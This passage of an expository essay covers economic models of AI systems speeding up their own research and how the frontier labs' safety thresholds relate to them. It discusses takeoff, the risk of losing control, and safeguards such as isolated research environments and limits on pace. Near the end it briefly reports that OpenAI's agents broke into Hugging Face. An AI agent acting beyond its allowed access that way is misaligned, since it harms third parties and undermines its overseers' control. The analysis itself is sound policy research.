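In March 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work across the whole economy, not from automating research. They noted that research and development has contributed only modestly to past economic growth. They also thought a researcher's job takes so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could already do many other jobs. On this view, AI should spread through ordinary work well before it transforms research.

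Erdil and Barnett were mainly concerned with economic value, while the companies' thresholds concern how fast AI itself improves. An AI that sped up only AI research would add little to the economy at first and could still be dangerous. Erdil and Barnett's point about abilities bears more directly on the thresholds, because it suggests that a model could have large effects elsewhere before any test of AI research gave a warning. Davidson had argued the opposite in 2023, expecting AI to take over AI research before most other work. The companies' use of AI since then supports Davidson on the order, though not necessarily on the size of the effect.

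Erdil thus helped produce a figure in Anthropic's threshold and, five months after Anthropic adopted it, published doubts about the importance of what it measured. Epoch AI took no official side. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later post in the same newsletter, carries a notice that such posts represent only their authors' views. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu soon left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy, so they had a commercial interest in their side of the argument.

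### The economists' calculation of 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combined these ideas in one model. Tom Cunningham and his coauthor Whitfill work at METR, and another coauthor, Trammell, works at Stanford and Epoch AI. METR published a note on the paper in July, and the authors revised it in September.

Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration without more staff or chips, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly. They used this point to correct Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

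The acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. **The return to research.** Both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set this number, their counterpart of *r*, at 1.
2. **The extra research effort from a more capable model.** The authors had almost no data on this, so they solved for the value that would tip the balance.
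3. **The extra capability from better software.** They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of about 6.5 in the model's units.

The threshold for software research to speed itself up is about 15% more research effort for every point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

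To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 16 points earlier, when the benefit of AI for engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point. Reaching the tipping point over the same period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

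However, changing one input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, estimated that software efficiency grows 10× a year when post-training is included. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1, and the tipping point would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% implied by the survey. But the authors thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point.

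The survey figures also average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest point may be worth more than 9%. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in their note for METR (2026) that the calibration was a very loose first draft and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the question. Companies could publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, but outsiders have almost no data on the cost of running agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so any estimate from 2024 is out of date.

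Cunningham and colleagues also described two ways an acceleration might happen without changing much. In the first, which they call a growth spurt, AI improves only some parts of model training. Suppose two processes each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until AI can help with the other process too.

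In the second, AI gets rapidly better at tasks with a clear score, including optimising its own algorithms, but not at work that is harder to check. The loop keeps running while the effects on the wider economy stay small. METR's results on open-ended tasks in November 2026 suggest this is a realistic possibility. It would complicate a company's safety tests, because cyberattacks and some mathematics also give quick feedback, so AI could improve at them along with AI research.

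Their model includes another loop, in which better AI earns more money, the company buys more chips, and the chips make the AI better still. This loop resembles the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expected, and it would work even if software research alone could not sustain itself. But it is slower, because power, factories and investors limit how quickly a company can add chips.

### Company scientists and takeoff modellers together

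On 28 September 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from 22 researchers. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Davidson and Eth. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The warning is the paper that used Ho and Whitfill's averages, and it makes the modellers' argument to governments.

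The paper judged a software-driven explosion consistent with the evidence, which it called preliminary and mixed. It found that diminishing returns would probably not prevent one, but that the evidence on computing power could support either conclusion. Data might be another limit, because text from the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers have avoided this problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate attempts and check which ones work. In fields such as biology, a model may have to wait for slower and more expensive results from the real world.

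The September paper also estimated the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In METR's RE-Bench, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, though the paper allowed for a number ten times smaller or larger.

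This is a calculation of capacity, and no company would have so many in practice. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's systems, and that OpenAI stops using those chips for its customers. Researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed often mentioned this trade-off between internal research and paying users. But even 1% of the total would be far more than the few thousand people who now work on leading models.

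The paper recommended that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. It also suggested limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period and running automated research in isolated environments. With reports on spending, outsiders could calculate *r* and the other numbers in Cunningham's condition instead of relying on a company's opinion of its own pace.

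### What later thresholds took from this work

Most of this research came after October 2024, when all three companies' policies already covered AI research, so it can't have inspired their first thresholds. Of the estimates of *r*, only those by Davidson and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho are older than Anthropic's threshold. The policies also influenced the research, since Forethought's interview study named them as a reason to study the subject.

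OpenAI had anticipated the main objection in its 2023 framework, which named computing power as a limit on what a research model could achieve. Google DeepMind's phrase "hyperbolic growth" describes what the formula predicts when *r* is above 1. Both companies therefore knew the basic argument before anyone had good estimates of *r* for AI.

OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out, and both documents use a factor of five. In AI 2027, a superhuman coder brings a fivefold speed-up, and OpenAI's policy counts a fivefold acceleration as critical. The match doesn't show that one influenced the other, because five is a common number and a company is unlikely to rewrite a policy that quickly. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so both documents may reflect earlier discussions there, but his employment shows only that they had people in common.

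OpenAI's requirement that the acceleration last several months is more clearly connected to the later research. It would exclude a brief speedup but not a long one, and progress can stay above its old pace for years even when *r* is below 1. OpenAI's test can therefore identify a large acceleration but can't show whether it will sustain itself.

Anthropic came closest to the economists' condition in July 2026, when it required that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. This corresponds to *r* above 1 in the formula, where growth speeds up as software improves. A month earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

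The evidence that Anthropic took the condition from the economists is of the two weakest grades, similar wording and close ties. Anton Korinek, an economist with a post at Anthropic, had written a paper with Davidson in April 2026 on when automated research leads to explosive growth. But the idea of self-reinforcing acceleration goes back to Good, and Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared in the same month as the policy.

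None of the three companies uses *r* as a threshold. A developer can't test a model for it before release, because *r* depends on how the whole field responds to more research effort. The companies instead use signs they can observe, such as a doubled pace or AI that replaces their staff, but these don't show whether the acceleration would continue.

The economists' work may have affected safeguards more than thresholds. The September paper, which Clark and Pachocki signed, recommended isolated research environments and limits on pace. Two months later, Anthropic announced a waiting period for new models and OpenAI described training without an internet connection. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the companies had a reason to adopt such measures even without a model of takeoff.
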